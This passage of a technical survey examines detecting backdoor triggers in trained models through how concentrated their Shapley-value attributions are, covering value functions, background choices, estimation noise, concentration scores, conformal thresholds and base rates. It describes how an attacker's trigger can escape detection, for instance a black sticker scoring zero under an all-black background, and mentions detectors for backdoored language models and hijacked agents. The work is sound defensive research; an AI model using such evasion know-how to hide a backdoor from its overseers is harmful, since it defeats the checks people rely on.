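We can measure how few features control a prediction more directly by looking for the smallest group that produces it alone. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's score at or above a chosen threshold when a mask replaces all the others. This requirement is weaker than logical sufficiency because the score only has to hold when the other features take the mask's values.

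Checking every subset would take too long, so their procedure masks features one at a time. At each step it tries masking each remaining feature, then masks the one whose loss lowers the score least, until no features are left. Then it restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold again. The restored features are one sufficient subset. The procedure masks them all and searches the rest of the input for another, stopping when the remaining features can no longer bring the score up to the threshold.

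On the override with four trigger features, the procedure masks all 16 ordinary features first, because masking them does not lower the model's output. For any threshold above 0 and up to 10, it then returns the four trigger features as a single subset. If any one trigger feature is enough to set off the override, it instead returns four subsets of one feature each. The first pass takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 evaluations of the model, whereas the exact Shapley formula uses the values of all 2²⁰ coalitions, just over a million.

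Létoffé and colleagues pair sufficient sets with contrastive ones, which are minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. In the two trigger games they are mirror images. Without ordinary features, and with B = 10, the measures compare as follows:

| | All four parts needed | Any one copy enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each trigger feature | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Drop in score when one is removed | 10 | 0 |
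| Smallest sufficient subset | 4 features | 1 feature |
| Smallest set whose removal stops the trigger | 1 feature | 4 features |

Ordinary features can also change the concentration without changing the smallest sufficient subset. In the override with four trigger features and c = −0.2, the trigger has 83% of the absolute attribution. If c is −1 instead, each trigger feature gets 5.7 and each ordinary feature −0.8, and the trigger's share falls to 64%. The smallest sufficient subset is still the same four features. Stronger evidence for "stop" therefore makes the attributions less concentrated, even though it doesn't change the final output.

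Two models can also have the same Shapley values but need different numbers of features to reach a threshold. An additive model in which four features add 3.14 each and 16 add −0.16 each has the same Shapley values as the override with c = −0.2. At a threshold of 5, two of the four features are sufficient in the additive model, because together they add 6.28, but the override needs all four.

Sufficiency is closer to what a trigger is supposed to do, but clean inputs can also have small sufficient subsets. Carter and colleagues applied their procedure to a model that rates beers from written reviews. One review contained three separate groups of words, each enough alone for the model to predict a positive aroma rating.

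## Turning a model into a game: features, background values and estimation

The override game came with a value for every coalition, but a trained model does not, because it expects a complete input. It cannot directly evaluate a stop sign with 60 of its 100 patches missing, for example. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a model becomes a game only when somebody defines what it means for a feature to be absent. A defender must make that decision and also choose the players and the output to explain. Exact Shapley values usually take too much computation, so the defender must then estimate them. Any of these steps can change the concentration score of the same input to the same model.

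### Players and outputs

The players in an image can be pixels or patches. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A 16 by 16 trigger is 256 players if the defender uses pixels, or one player if the defender uses patches and the trigger lines up with one of them. If the trigger is offset from the grid by half a patch in both directions, it covers parts of four patches. Spreading a trigger over more players lowers the largest single share of the attribution, as in the override game, so the grid's position could have a large effect on the score.

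Text and tables raise the same issue. A rare trigger word may consist of several tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A single categorical column in a table becomes many players if the software gives each possible value its own yes-or-no column. Players can also be larger units, such as the claims in Zhang and colleagues' study of forecasts, or parts of the model itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, mentions work that treats neurons as the players.

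The defender must then choose which model output v(S) measures. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey use the logit of one class. With that choice, however, a patch that raises every class's logit by 5 gets an attribution of 5 even though it changes no probability. Using the margin, which is one class's logit minus another's, avoids this problem.

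Suppose that in a two-class road-sign model, the margin of "speed limit" over "stop" is −3 on the background alone. A trigger patch adds 14 to the margin, and each of 19 other patches subtracts 0.2. If v is the margin, the trigger receives 79% of the total absolute attribution. If v is the probability of "speed limit", which is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), the trigger's share rises to 97%, because the probability is close to 0 without the trigger and close to 1 with it, so the other patches barely change it. Either choice of v is defensible, but the scores are comparable only if the defender uses the same one for the clean images.

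### Background values that contain the trigger

The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace it with a fixed background value. If b is the background input, then

v(S) = f(x_S, b_{N∖S}),

where x is the actual input. Chen and colleagues give an example of how arbitrary b can be. A linear model has a column for gender, and the background value of every column is zero. If the column codes male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If it codes male as 1, the same man's gender gets −10, although the two models make identical predictions.

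Real inputs can also contain the background value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that this makes it ambiguous whether a feature is missing or just happens to equal the background. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an example with integrated gradients. Melanomas are often dark, so a black background would leave the lesion with almost no attribution.

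An attacker can benefit from this. Suppose the trigger is a black sticker that covers one patch of a road sign, and the defender uses an all-black background. Replacing the sticker with black changes nothing, so the sticker is a null player and gets an attribution of zero, even though it decides the model's output. If the model reacts to the sticker whatever surrounds it, the sticker is in effect present in every coalition, including the empty one. In the override game, v would then be 10 for all coalitions, so all 20 features would be null players and the concentration score would be 0/0. If the model instead recognises the sticker by its contrast with the sign, the surrounding patches reveal it as they join the coalition, and they receive the attribution for its effect.

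The same background can make a clean image look suspicious. On a clean stop sign, the black background puts a sticker on the sign whenever the patch in that position is absent. Suppose v is the "stop" score, which stays at 0 while the sticker is there, and each of the other 19 patches adds 0.5 once the sticker is gone. The patch in the sticker's position adds nothing by itself, but when it joins, it lets the patches already present contribute, which adds 4.75 on average. The other patches get 0.25 each, also 4.75 in total. An ordinary piece of the sign therefore gets half of the attribution, so the test might flag the clean image while giving no score for the poisoned one.

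Grey or blurred backgrounds have the same problem with other triggers. Drawing the background values from many clean images works better, because the black sticker is then a null player only if those images are also black in that spot.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

There are two common ways to average over background values:

- **Marginal (interventional):** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{N∖S})], where X is a randomly chosen clean input. The program pastes the features in S onto other inputs, whether or not they fit together, and averages the outputs.
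- **Conditional (observational):** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only inputs that agree with the actual one on the features in S.

If the letters of a stop sign are present, a marginal value function may surround them with a yellow diamond, while a conditional one will almost always fill in a red octagon. The two functions are equal if the features are statistically independent.

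Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional expectations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the theory of causality to argue that marginal expectations are the right choice for dropping a feature. They add that the original theory of SHAP used conditional expectations, with marginal ones only as an approximation. Sarpong and Commey cite the opposite view from work on risk management, that marginal values are flawed because they depend on inputs that never occur.

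*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise. Network traffic obeys rules. For example, a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. Mixing two connections can break such a rule. The paper proves that if the explanation method evaluates only valid inputs, two models that agree on all valid inputs get the same explanation. Evaluating even one invalid input can make the explanations differ. The Shapley values of a supplier's model could therefore depend on behaviour it never shows in service.

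For detecting triggers, the marginal version still has a strong advantage. Pasting a yellow square onto a random clean image produces almost the same kind of image the attacker used in training, so the defender wants to know how the model responds to it. The conditional version requires the distribution of the rest of the image given the yellow square, which the defender can't learn from clean images because they contain no yellow squares. Even without a trigger, the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be approximated for the various coalitions, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

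Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examine what happens when few examples match the input. Suppose none of the input's feature values occurs anywhere else in the data. Fixing any one feature then leaves the input as the only matching example, so the first feature fixed accounts for the whole change in output and later ones add nothing. Each feature is equally likely to be first, so all features get equal attributions, whatever the model does.

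In a demonstration on records of 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also assigned attributions to the other seven. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise, which made every value unique, all ten features got identical attributions. A concentration test based on those attributions would find no difference between inputs.

If only one value is unique, the error goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a table has 50 columns that contribute equally and independently to the output, plus a serial number that the model does not use. Under the marginal value function, each of the 50 columns gets 2% of the attribution and the serial number gets none. Under the conditional value function, the serial number identifies the row, so adding it moves the value straight to the final output. This is the override game with a one-feature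 trigger, except that the model does not use the feature. The serial number gets half of the attribution and each of the other columns gets 1%, so a clean row would look as if a single column dominated it.

### Proof and evidence from malware detection

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that conditional Shapley values can credit unused features in general. They consider a detector that sees two features of a program file, B and R, but uses only B, so that f(B, R) = g(B). With two players, the Shapley value of R is

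φ_R = ½[v(R) − v(∅)] + ½[v(B, R) − v(B)].

The second bracket is zero, because the output is already g(b) once B has its actual value b. In the first bracket, v(∅) is the average of g(B) over all files, and v(R) is its average over files with the same value of R. This leaves

φ_R = ½(E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)]).

R therefore gets credit whenever it helps predict g(B). The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this because R is not a null player in the conditional game, even though the model ignores it. The sign of φ_R can also change with the dataset. If files with R = r have above-average values of g(B) in one collection and below-average values in another, R counts for "malware" in the first and against it in the second.

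Suppose m features each reveal the same fact, such as whether somebody compressed the program to disguise it, and the detector uses only one of them. The first of the m to join the coalition accounts for the whole change in value, so each gets 1/m of the credit. With five such features, each gets 20%, whereas a marginal value function would give all the credit to the one that the detector uses.

Mohseni and colleagues also measured how strongly malware features depend on one another. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, two datasets of Windows program files, the feature groups describing byte frequencies, text strings and byte entropy were correlated. In EMBER-2024, groups describing a file's structure and digital signature jointly carried information about the label that they did not carry separately.

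To test the 1/m rule, the researchers added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. With 20 features and one copy of each, the total attribution of the originals in a LightGBM detector (a large set of decision trees) fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a drop of 49.5% against a predicted 50%. The copies received 2.262. As the number of copies rose to 100, the average drop was 44.6%, well short of what the rule predicts for so many copies. The average drop in XGBoost, a second tree-based detector, was 37.9%, with results ranging from drops of more than 80% to slight increases.

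These experiments support the proof less directly than the 49.5% figure might lead readers to think. The study describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the plateau by saying that further copies enter few or no splits in the trees. Copies can enter splits only if the researchers trained the trees on the enlarged table, and a tree that splits on a copy uses it. So at least part of the credit may have moved because the model changed, though the proof does not depend on this experiment.

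### When one coalition is enough

Security researchers have also used Shapley values to find which sensor in a system an attacker has tampered with. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) treats the sensor readings as players. It defines v(S) as the negative logarithm of the probability density of the readings in S under normal operation, so unusual readings have high values. Each coalition has its own density function, so the method needs no background values. The test flags a sensor if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. The paper compares this test with one that needs much less computation because it uses only v(i), the value of sensor i alone.

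If the readings are independent, the two tests are identical. The joint density of independent readings is the product of their individual densities, so the logarithms add, and sensor i adds v(i) to every coalition it joins. Its Shapley value is therefore v(i), which takes one calculation. Simulations with 20 million samples gave both tests the same error rates, such as 0.87% when the attacker added 10 to a reading with a standard deviation of 2.

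The equivalence holds for any game in which the values of single players add up to the value of each coalition. A trigger with several necessary parts breaks that condition. In the override game with four trigger features, each of them has v(i) = 0, so a test of single features would miss the trigger. If one feature is enough to activate the trigger, its v(i) is 10 and the same test finds it with little computation.

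Dependence between sensors can make the Shapley test blame the wrong one. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second. As the attack grew, the probability that the test flagged the first sensor approached 1. The formula explains why. The first sensor's Shapley value is

φ₁ = ½v(1) + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)],

and the bracket measures how surprising the first reading is given the second. A normal reading is very surprising next to one that the attacker has shifted by a large amount. The test based on v(1) ignores the second sensor, so its false alarms do not increase.

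A concentration score would react differently, because it uses shares of the attribution instead of a fixed threshold for each player. For two Gaussian sensors with equal variances and correlation ρ, the unattacked sensor's share approaches ρ²/2 as the attack grows. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit is 32%, which leaves the attacked sensor with 68%.

Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, repeat the comparison with classifiers that know what the attack looks like. Here v(S) is the logarithm of how much more likely the readings in S are under an attack on the first sensor than in normal operation. The two tests are again identical for independent sensors. For strongly dependent ones, the paper reports that the Shapley test is better if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative. With a standard deviation of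 2 and an attack that adds 3, it gives these error rates:

| Correlation | Test using v(1) | Shapley test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22.65% | 3.05% |
| −0.8 | 22.65% | 31.36% |

The difference between the two rows cannot be right. Reversing the sign of every reading from the second sensor turns a correlation of −0.8 into 0.8 without changing any likelihood ratio, so the Shapley values and the error rate must stay the same. The proof wrongly treats a coefficient proportional to the correlation as positive even when the correlation is negative. The 3.05% figure is also too low, since the best possible test using both readings would have an error rate of about 10.6%. The paper's formula for the Shapley value implies about 11.9% for either sign of the correlation, roughly half the error of the single-sensor test. Dependence helps here because the second reading reveals some of the noise in the first.

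### Estimating the values

Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features. Beyond that, defenders mostly choose among four methods:

| Method | Models | Main cost | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Any | About n coalitions per random order of n features | Only in the limit, unless the game is additive |
| KernelSHAP | Any | One value per sampled coalition | Only if it uses every coalition |
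| TreeSHAP | Decision trees | About T·L·D² steps for T trees with L leaves and depth D | Yes, for its value function |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Passes through the network for each background input | Not in general |

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of feature orders. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. In an additive game, a single order gives the exact Shapley values. For 100 patches and 100 orders, the method needs 9,902 coalition values, counting the empty and full coalitions once each. If each value is an average over 50 background images, one input requires nearly half a million model evaluations.

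KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It fits a straight-line model that predicts v(S) from which features are in S, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. A coalition of s features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the program forces the fit to match those two values exactly. With all 2ⁿ coalitions, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. With a sample, they are estimates. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) measured the error over 100 repeated runs on each of 100 examples per dataset, with 256 samples per run. The bias was close to zero, and the variance was often much larger.

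Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement reduces the variance. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares the paired forms of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on a ten-feature example. Permutation sampling had the smaller error for the same number of samples, but each sample takes more evaluations, and KernelSHAP did better for the same number of evaluations. Zhang and colleagues use a newer regression method, Leverage SHAP, which chooses coalitions so that the number needed grows only a little faster than the number of features.

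TreeSHAP avoids sampling by tracking all possible coalitions through a decision tree at once. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, it takes on the order of 230,000 steps. It can use a marginal value function or one that estimates conditional averages from the training examples that followed each branch. The two give different answers when features are correlated, so TreeSHAP's results are exact only for the value function the defender chose.

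DeepSHAP, the method in Kiourti and colleagues' trigger detector, passes credit backwards through a network one layer at a time. Its attributions can therefore change when the network groups its operations differently, even if the function stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with an analogy. Suppose the output is x₁·x₂·x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and background values of 0. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. But if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, the layer-by-layer method gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 each to x₁ and x₂.

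DeepSHAP is not always exact for networks built from linear and ReLU layers with a single background input, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) A single neuron provides a counterexample. For ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both features equal to 1 and a background of zeros, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP divides the output in proportion to the linear terms and gets 1.33 and 0.67, which reduces the larger share from 75% to 67%. Results obtained with DeepSHAP are therefore evidence about DeepSHAP attributions, which may be more or less concentrated than the exact Shapley values.

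### How sampling noise hides a trigger

Sampling error especially affects a concentration score because the score adds up absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Consider an input with 1,000 nearly irrelevant features and a trigger whose attribution is 10. Each irrelevant feature's marginal contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across coalitions. After 100 random orders, the estimate for each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Its average absolute value is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. Together, the 1,000 features have about 40 units of spurious absolute attribution, four times as much as the trigger.

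| Random orders | Spurious attribution | Trigger's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

The middle row already requires about ten million coalition values for one input. The signed estimates add up to v(N) − v(∅) however noisy they are, so checking the total would not reveal the noise. Using fewer players reduces it. With 100 features whose contributions vary by the same amount, 100 orders would produce about 4 units of noise.

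Noise also spreads the attributions of clean inputs, so the clean reference scores and the live scores need the same number of orders. If a defender estimates the reference scores with 10,000 orders but uses only 100 for live inputs to save time, poisoned inputs may look less concentrated than the clean ones.

Exact null players add no noise under permutation sampling, because each of their recorded contributions is zero. KernelSHAP fits all the coefficients together, so an uneven sample of coalitions can give a null player a nonzero attribution. Decision trees often have many null players under a marginal value function, since any column that no tree splits on is a null player. In an image network, nearly every pixel has a small effect on the output, so most features can add noise.

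## Measuring concentration and setting the alarm threshold

To turn a list of Shapley values into an alarm, a defender needs a score for how concentrated the values are and a threshold for that score. The score starts from each feature's share of the total absolute attribution:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|).

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines the same shares for any attribution method and uses their entropy to measure how complex an explanation is. Concentration is desirable there because explanations with few features are easier to understand.

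### Four scores

- **Top-k share:** the sum of the k largest shares.
- **Entropy:** H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where a share of zero adds nothing.
- **Effective number of features:** 1 / Σ pᵢ².
- **Gini index:** G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ᵢ₎ · (n − i + ½)/n, where p₍₁₎ is the smallest share and p₍ₙ₎ the largest.

If m of the n features have equal shares and the rest have none, the entropy is ln m, the effective number is m, the Gini index is 1 − m/n, and the top-k share is k/m for k up to m. Concentrated attributions therefore give a high top-k share and a high Gini index, but low entropy and a low effective number.

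The table gives scores for four inputs with 20 features each. The first two inputs contain triggers, and their Shapley values come from the override game with B = 10 and c = −0.2. The third is a clean review in which one strong word has an attribution of 5 and the other 19 have 0.1 each. In the fourth, every feature has an attribution of 0.3.

| Input | Top-1 share | Top-4 share | Entropy | Effective number | Gini index |
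|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature trigger | 86% | 88% | 0.81 | 1.3 | 0.81 |
| Four-feature trigger | 21% | 83% | 2.08 | 5.7 | 0.63 |
| Clean review, one strong word | 72% | 77% | 1.40 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Clean input, evenly spread | 5% | 20% | 3.00 | 20 | 0 |

Any cut-off on the effective number, entropy, Gini index or top-1 share that catches the four-feature trigger also flags the clean review. Only the top-4 share ranks both triggers above the review, and the margin is small. If the strong word's attribution rises from 5 to 8, the review's top-4 share becomes 84%, just above that of the four-feature trigger.

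The top-4 share also works here because k happens to match the trigger's size, which a defender would not know. The top-3 share is 62% for the four-feature trigger and 75% for the review. An eight-feature trigger in the same game would have a top-4 share of only 43%.

All these scores ignore the signs of the attributions. In the override game, the ordinary features count against the target label, so a defender could drop the negative attributions and compute shares among only the positive ones. Both triggers would then have a top-4 share of 100%, while the review would stay at 77%, or at 84% with the stronger word. The effective number of the four-feature trigger would fall only to 4, well above the review's 1.9. Dropping negative attributions helps only if the rest of the input opposes the target label. In the earlier example with unchanged labels, all 20 attributions were 0.5, so neither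 a different score nor a different treatment of signs would help.

Scores can also disagree on real data. In a study unrelated to backdoors, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated shares from SHAP values for a network that predicts how risky people find a motorway manoeuvre. In one hard-braking event, the top-1 share rose with perceived risk, indicating more concentration, but so did the entropy, which indicates less. He and colleagues also define the effective number differently, as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, which gives small shares more weight and would put the four-feature trigger at 8.0 instead of 5.7.

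A poorly chosen statistic can hide a trigger completely, as an older detector shows. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) looks for adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make an ordinary model err. It masks one pixel at a time and takes the fall in the predicted class's probability as that pixel's attribution. It then flags images whose attributions have a wide interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This separated altered photographs from natural ones well. But the interquartile range is zero for all four inputs in the table, because it leaves out the top quarter of the attributions, where a small trigger would be.

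### Longer and shorter inputs

The length of the input affects the scores in different ways:

| Score | After adding null players | After duplicating the whole list of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k share | No change | Falls |
| Entropy | No change | Rises by ln 2 |
| Effective number | No change | Doubles |
| Gini index | Rises | No change |

Hurley and Rickard (2008) argue in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that a good measure should behave as the Gini index does in both columns. These are two of their six criteria. Of the fifteen measures they compare, only the Gini index meets all six. They also examine the square root of Σ pᵢ², whose inverse square is the effective number, and it fails both criteria on length. Four of the six criteria come from the study of wealth, where adding people with no money makes a population more unequal.

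For a trigger test, though, sensitivity to null players is a drawback. Adding 20 of them to the evenly spread input raises its Gini index from 0 to 0.5, although the model still uses the same 20 features. If a table had many columns that no decision tree uses, the attributions would look concentrated on every row.

The effective number has a different problem on short inputs, because it cannot exceed the number of features. A clean five-word sentence scores at most 5, so a cut-off high enough to catch the four-feature trigger, which scores 5.7, flags every input with five or fewer features. Clean and triggered inputs are easier to tell apart when they are long. A one-feature override has more than half of the absolute attribution whenever the rest of the input opposes it, which keeps its effective number below 4 at any length, while a clean input with attribution spread evenly over 200 features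 scores 200.

### Calibrating on clean inputs

The Shapley axioms don't define a normal level of concentration, so the defender has to estimate one from clean inputs. The simplest method is to score 1,000 of them and set the threshold at the first percentile of their effective numbers. About 1% of future clean inputs should then fall below it.

Conformal detection turns this rule of thumb into a guarantee. The defender sets aside M clean inputs for calibration and gives each new input x the p-value

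p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as concentrated as x) / (M + 1).

The test flags x if p(x) is at most α, the highest acceptable false positive rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this procedure for outliers in general in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the test flags x only if it is among the five most concentrated of the 100 inputs. If x is clean and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, this happens with probability at most 5%. The bound requires no other assumptions about the model or the score. With M calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 clean inputs and a 0.1% target at least 999.

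This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the actual false positive rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points and exceeds 5% nearly half the time. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with an "unlucky" calibration set will keep using it, so a guarantee that holds on average is little comfort.

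Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, a paper from the 2023 NeurIPS conference, had already applied conformal detection to backdoors with a guarantee for the particular calibration set. They choose the threshold λ so that the fraction of calibration scores at or below it is

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2M),

where higher scores are more suspicious. If clean inputs and calibration inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, the false positive rate is then at most α with probability 1 − δ. With their default of 1,000 clean inputs and δ = 5%, the square root comes to 4.3 percentage points. A defender who wants a 5% limit may therefore leave only seven of the 1,000 clean inputs above the threshold. A 1% limit takes more than 18,000 clean inputs.

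The requirement is so large because the bound holds for all thresholds at once. If the defender commits in advance to setting the threshold at the level of the most concentrated clean input, 299 clean inputs are enough, because the chance that the false positive rate exceeds 1% is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. However, this threshold can be very strict. A single clean review like the one in the table would raise it too high to detect the four-feature trigger.

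The guarantee of Xian and colleagues applies to any score with a continuous distribution, which would include most concentration scores. They explain that no such guarantee is possible for the true positive rate because the defender does not know what poisoned inputs look like. Their own score measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of clean inputs. Across ten attacks on a road-sign dataset, the AUROC of this score ranged from 0.71 to 0.99.

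*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor. It protects agents that follow written instructions to operate a phone or computer. Its detector measures how far the agent's internal state moves when it blurs up to four regions of the screen, one at a time, and how far the state moves when the instruction changes. The first measurement resembles the attribution of a single patch, although neither is a Shapley value. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate averaged between 0.6% and 0.8% over 20 random splits of the data, and reached 2.3% in the worst split. The detector caught between 90% and 100% of the poisoned steps in five attacks. When the target was lowered to 0.5%, the true positive rate for the hardest attack fell to 57%. At that target, the threshold for the hardest attacks depended on only one or two calibration scores.

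Conformal detection can also bound the rate of missed detections. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to look for poisoned image–caption pairs in training data. They calibrate on suspected poisoned pairs, so the guarantee limits the share of poisoned pairs that the test misses, but not the rate of false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the suspects are exchangeable with the poisoned pairs still to be found. This is doubtful because the method's first stage selects as suspects the pairs whose captions fit their images worst.

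Exchangeability is also the weakest assumption in the clean-input version. A new camera or a snowy winter can change how concentrated the attributions of clean road signs are, after which the old threshold no longer gives the intended error rate. Undetected poisoned images in the calibration set cause missed detections. With 999 calibration images and a 1% target, a new poisoned image raises no alarm if ten poisoned calibration images have attributions at least as concentrated as its own.

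### Separate thresholds by length and class

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all clean inputs. In experiments by Kou and colleagues, every false alarm came from the most unusual 5% or so of clean steps, and about one in seven of those steps set off an alarm.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how passage length affects detectors of AI-written text. They set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages, then applied it to 10-token passages. One detector, Binoculars, flagged 29% of the short human-written passages, while another, based on the average log-likelihood of the tokens, flagged 1%. The rates differed because the average score of human text stayed the same at all lengths for Binoculars but fell on short passages for the other detector. A single threshold can therefore be too loose or too strict on short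 inputs, depending on the score. It would be too loose for the effective number, for the reason given above.

Janga and Zhan calibrated a separate conformal threshold for each length, and the average false positive rate was about 5% at every length from 10 to 200 tokens. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) had earlier proposed thresholds for length intervals of fixed width, but the false positive rate still varies with length within a wide interval. A single threshold for passages of 10 to 100 tokens gave Binoculars a false positive rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

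The same proof applies within each group, so it also holds for groups based on class. The defender doesn't know the true class of a new image and has to use the model's prediction, so an image labelled "speed limit" would be compared only with clean images that the model also labels "speed limit". Without such groups, a 5% false positive rate over ten equally common classes could be 1% in nine classes and 41% in the tenth. Janga and Zhan found a gap of this kind between sources of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector with one pooled threshold flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news articles.

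Grouping requires a lot of clean data. With 40 labels, three length ranges and a 1% target, the defender needs at least 99 clean inputs per group, or 40 × 3 × 99 = 11,880 in total. Kou and colleagues avoid groups by fitting a line that predicts how large each effect should be on a clean step, given how unusual the step is, and scoring how far the observed effect is from that prediction. Replacing this adjustment with a simple ratio of the two effects cut the true positive rate for the hardest attack from 90% to 51%. A defender could fit a similar line for concentration against input length, as long as separate clean inputs are used to fit the line and set the threshold.

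### When poisoned inputs are rare

A small false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Let π be the fraction of inputs that are poisoned, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. The fraction of alarms that are genuine, called the precision, is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose that T is 95% and one input in 1,000 is poisoned. A million inputs then contain 1,000 poisoned ones, and the results are:

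| False positive rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

At a 5% false positive rate, only about 2% of the alarms are real. The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally also catch fewer poisoned inputs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson likewise concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector of rare attacks on computer networks.

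The 5% row is close to the results for *SpecGuard* (2026), a recent backdoor detector. *SpecGuard* measures how often a large language model accepts the words a small clean model proposes, which happens less when a backdoor is active. At a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate was between 3.3% and 9.7% across four attacks. The paper describes this as a manageable burden of false alarms. At these rates, if one query in 1,000 were poisoned, between 1.0% and 2.8% of the alarms would be genuine.

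Benchmarks with a high proportion of attacks overstate how precise a detector will be when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The better of two detectors had a precision of 89% when one in ten inputs was an attack, but 7% when one in 1,000 was.

Precision also depends on which clean inputs the detector receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. A concentration test would have the same weakness if many clean inputs resembled the review with one strong word.

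Precision can be higher when a defender scores training data, because poison can be more common there. Kou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training steps. At that rate, a test with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 68%. At the 0.5% that Chen, Li and colleagues used, its precision would be 8.7%.

A defender who scores inputs in batches can instead limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the first i inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values this keeps the expected value of that share at or below q. But if a batch of 1,000 has only one poisoned input and q = 10%, that input's p-value must be at most 0.0001 for the procedure to flag it alone. A p-value that small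 requires at least 9,999 clean calibration inputs, and with exactly that many, the poisoned input must be more concentrated than all of them.

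## Measured separation in image classifiers

In the override game, a small trigger concentrates the Shapley values. Only experiments can show whether the same happens in trained networks, and the image experiments that come closest to testing this date from 2019 to 2024. Of the two largest, one by Kiourti and colleagues looked for unusual maps of approximate Shapley values, and a later one looked for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. Both separated poisoned images from clean ones well on average, but their results conflict for triggers that cover the whole image.

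### Unusual attribution maps

Kiourti and colleagues tested their detector on 409 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). The trigger was fixed in 376 models, while the other 33 responded to a range of patterns in several positions. The triggers included squares of 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 pixels, scattered single pixels, random noise, Instagram filters and "smooth" triggers, which add a faint pattern without sharp edges to the whole image. The researchers kept only models with an attack success rate of roughly 90% or more, so their results describe backdoors that work reliably.

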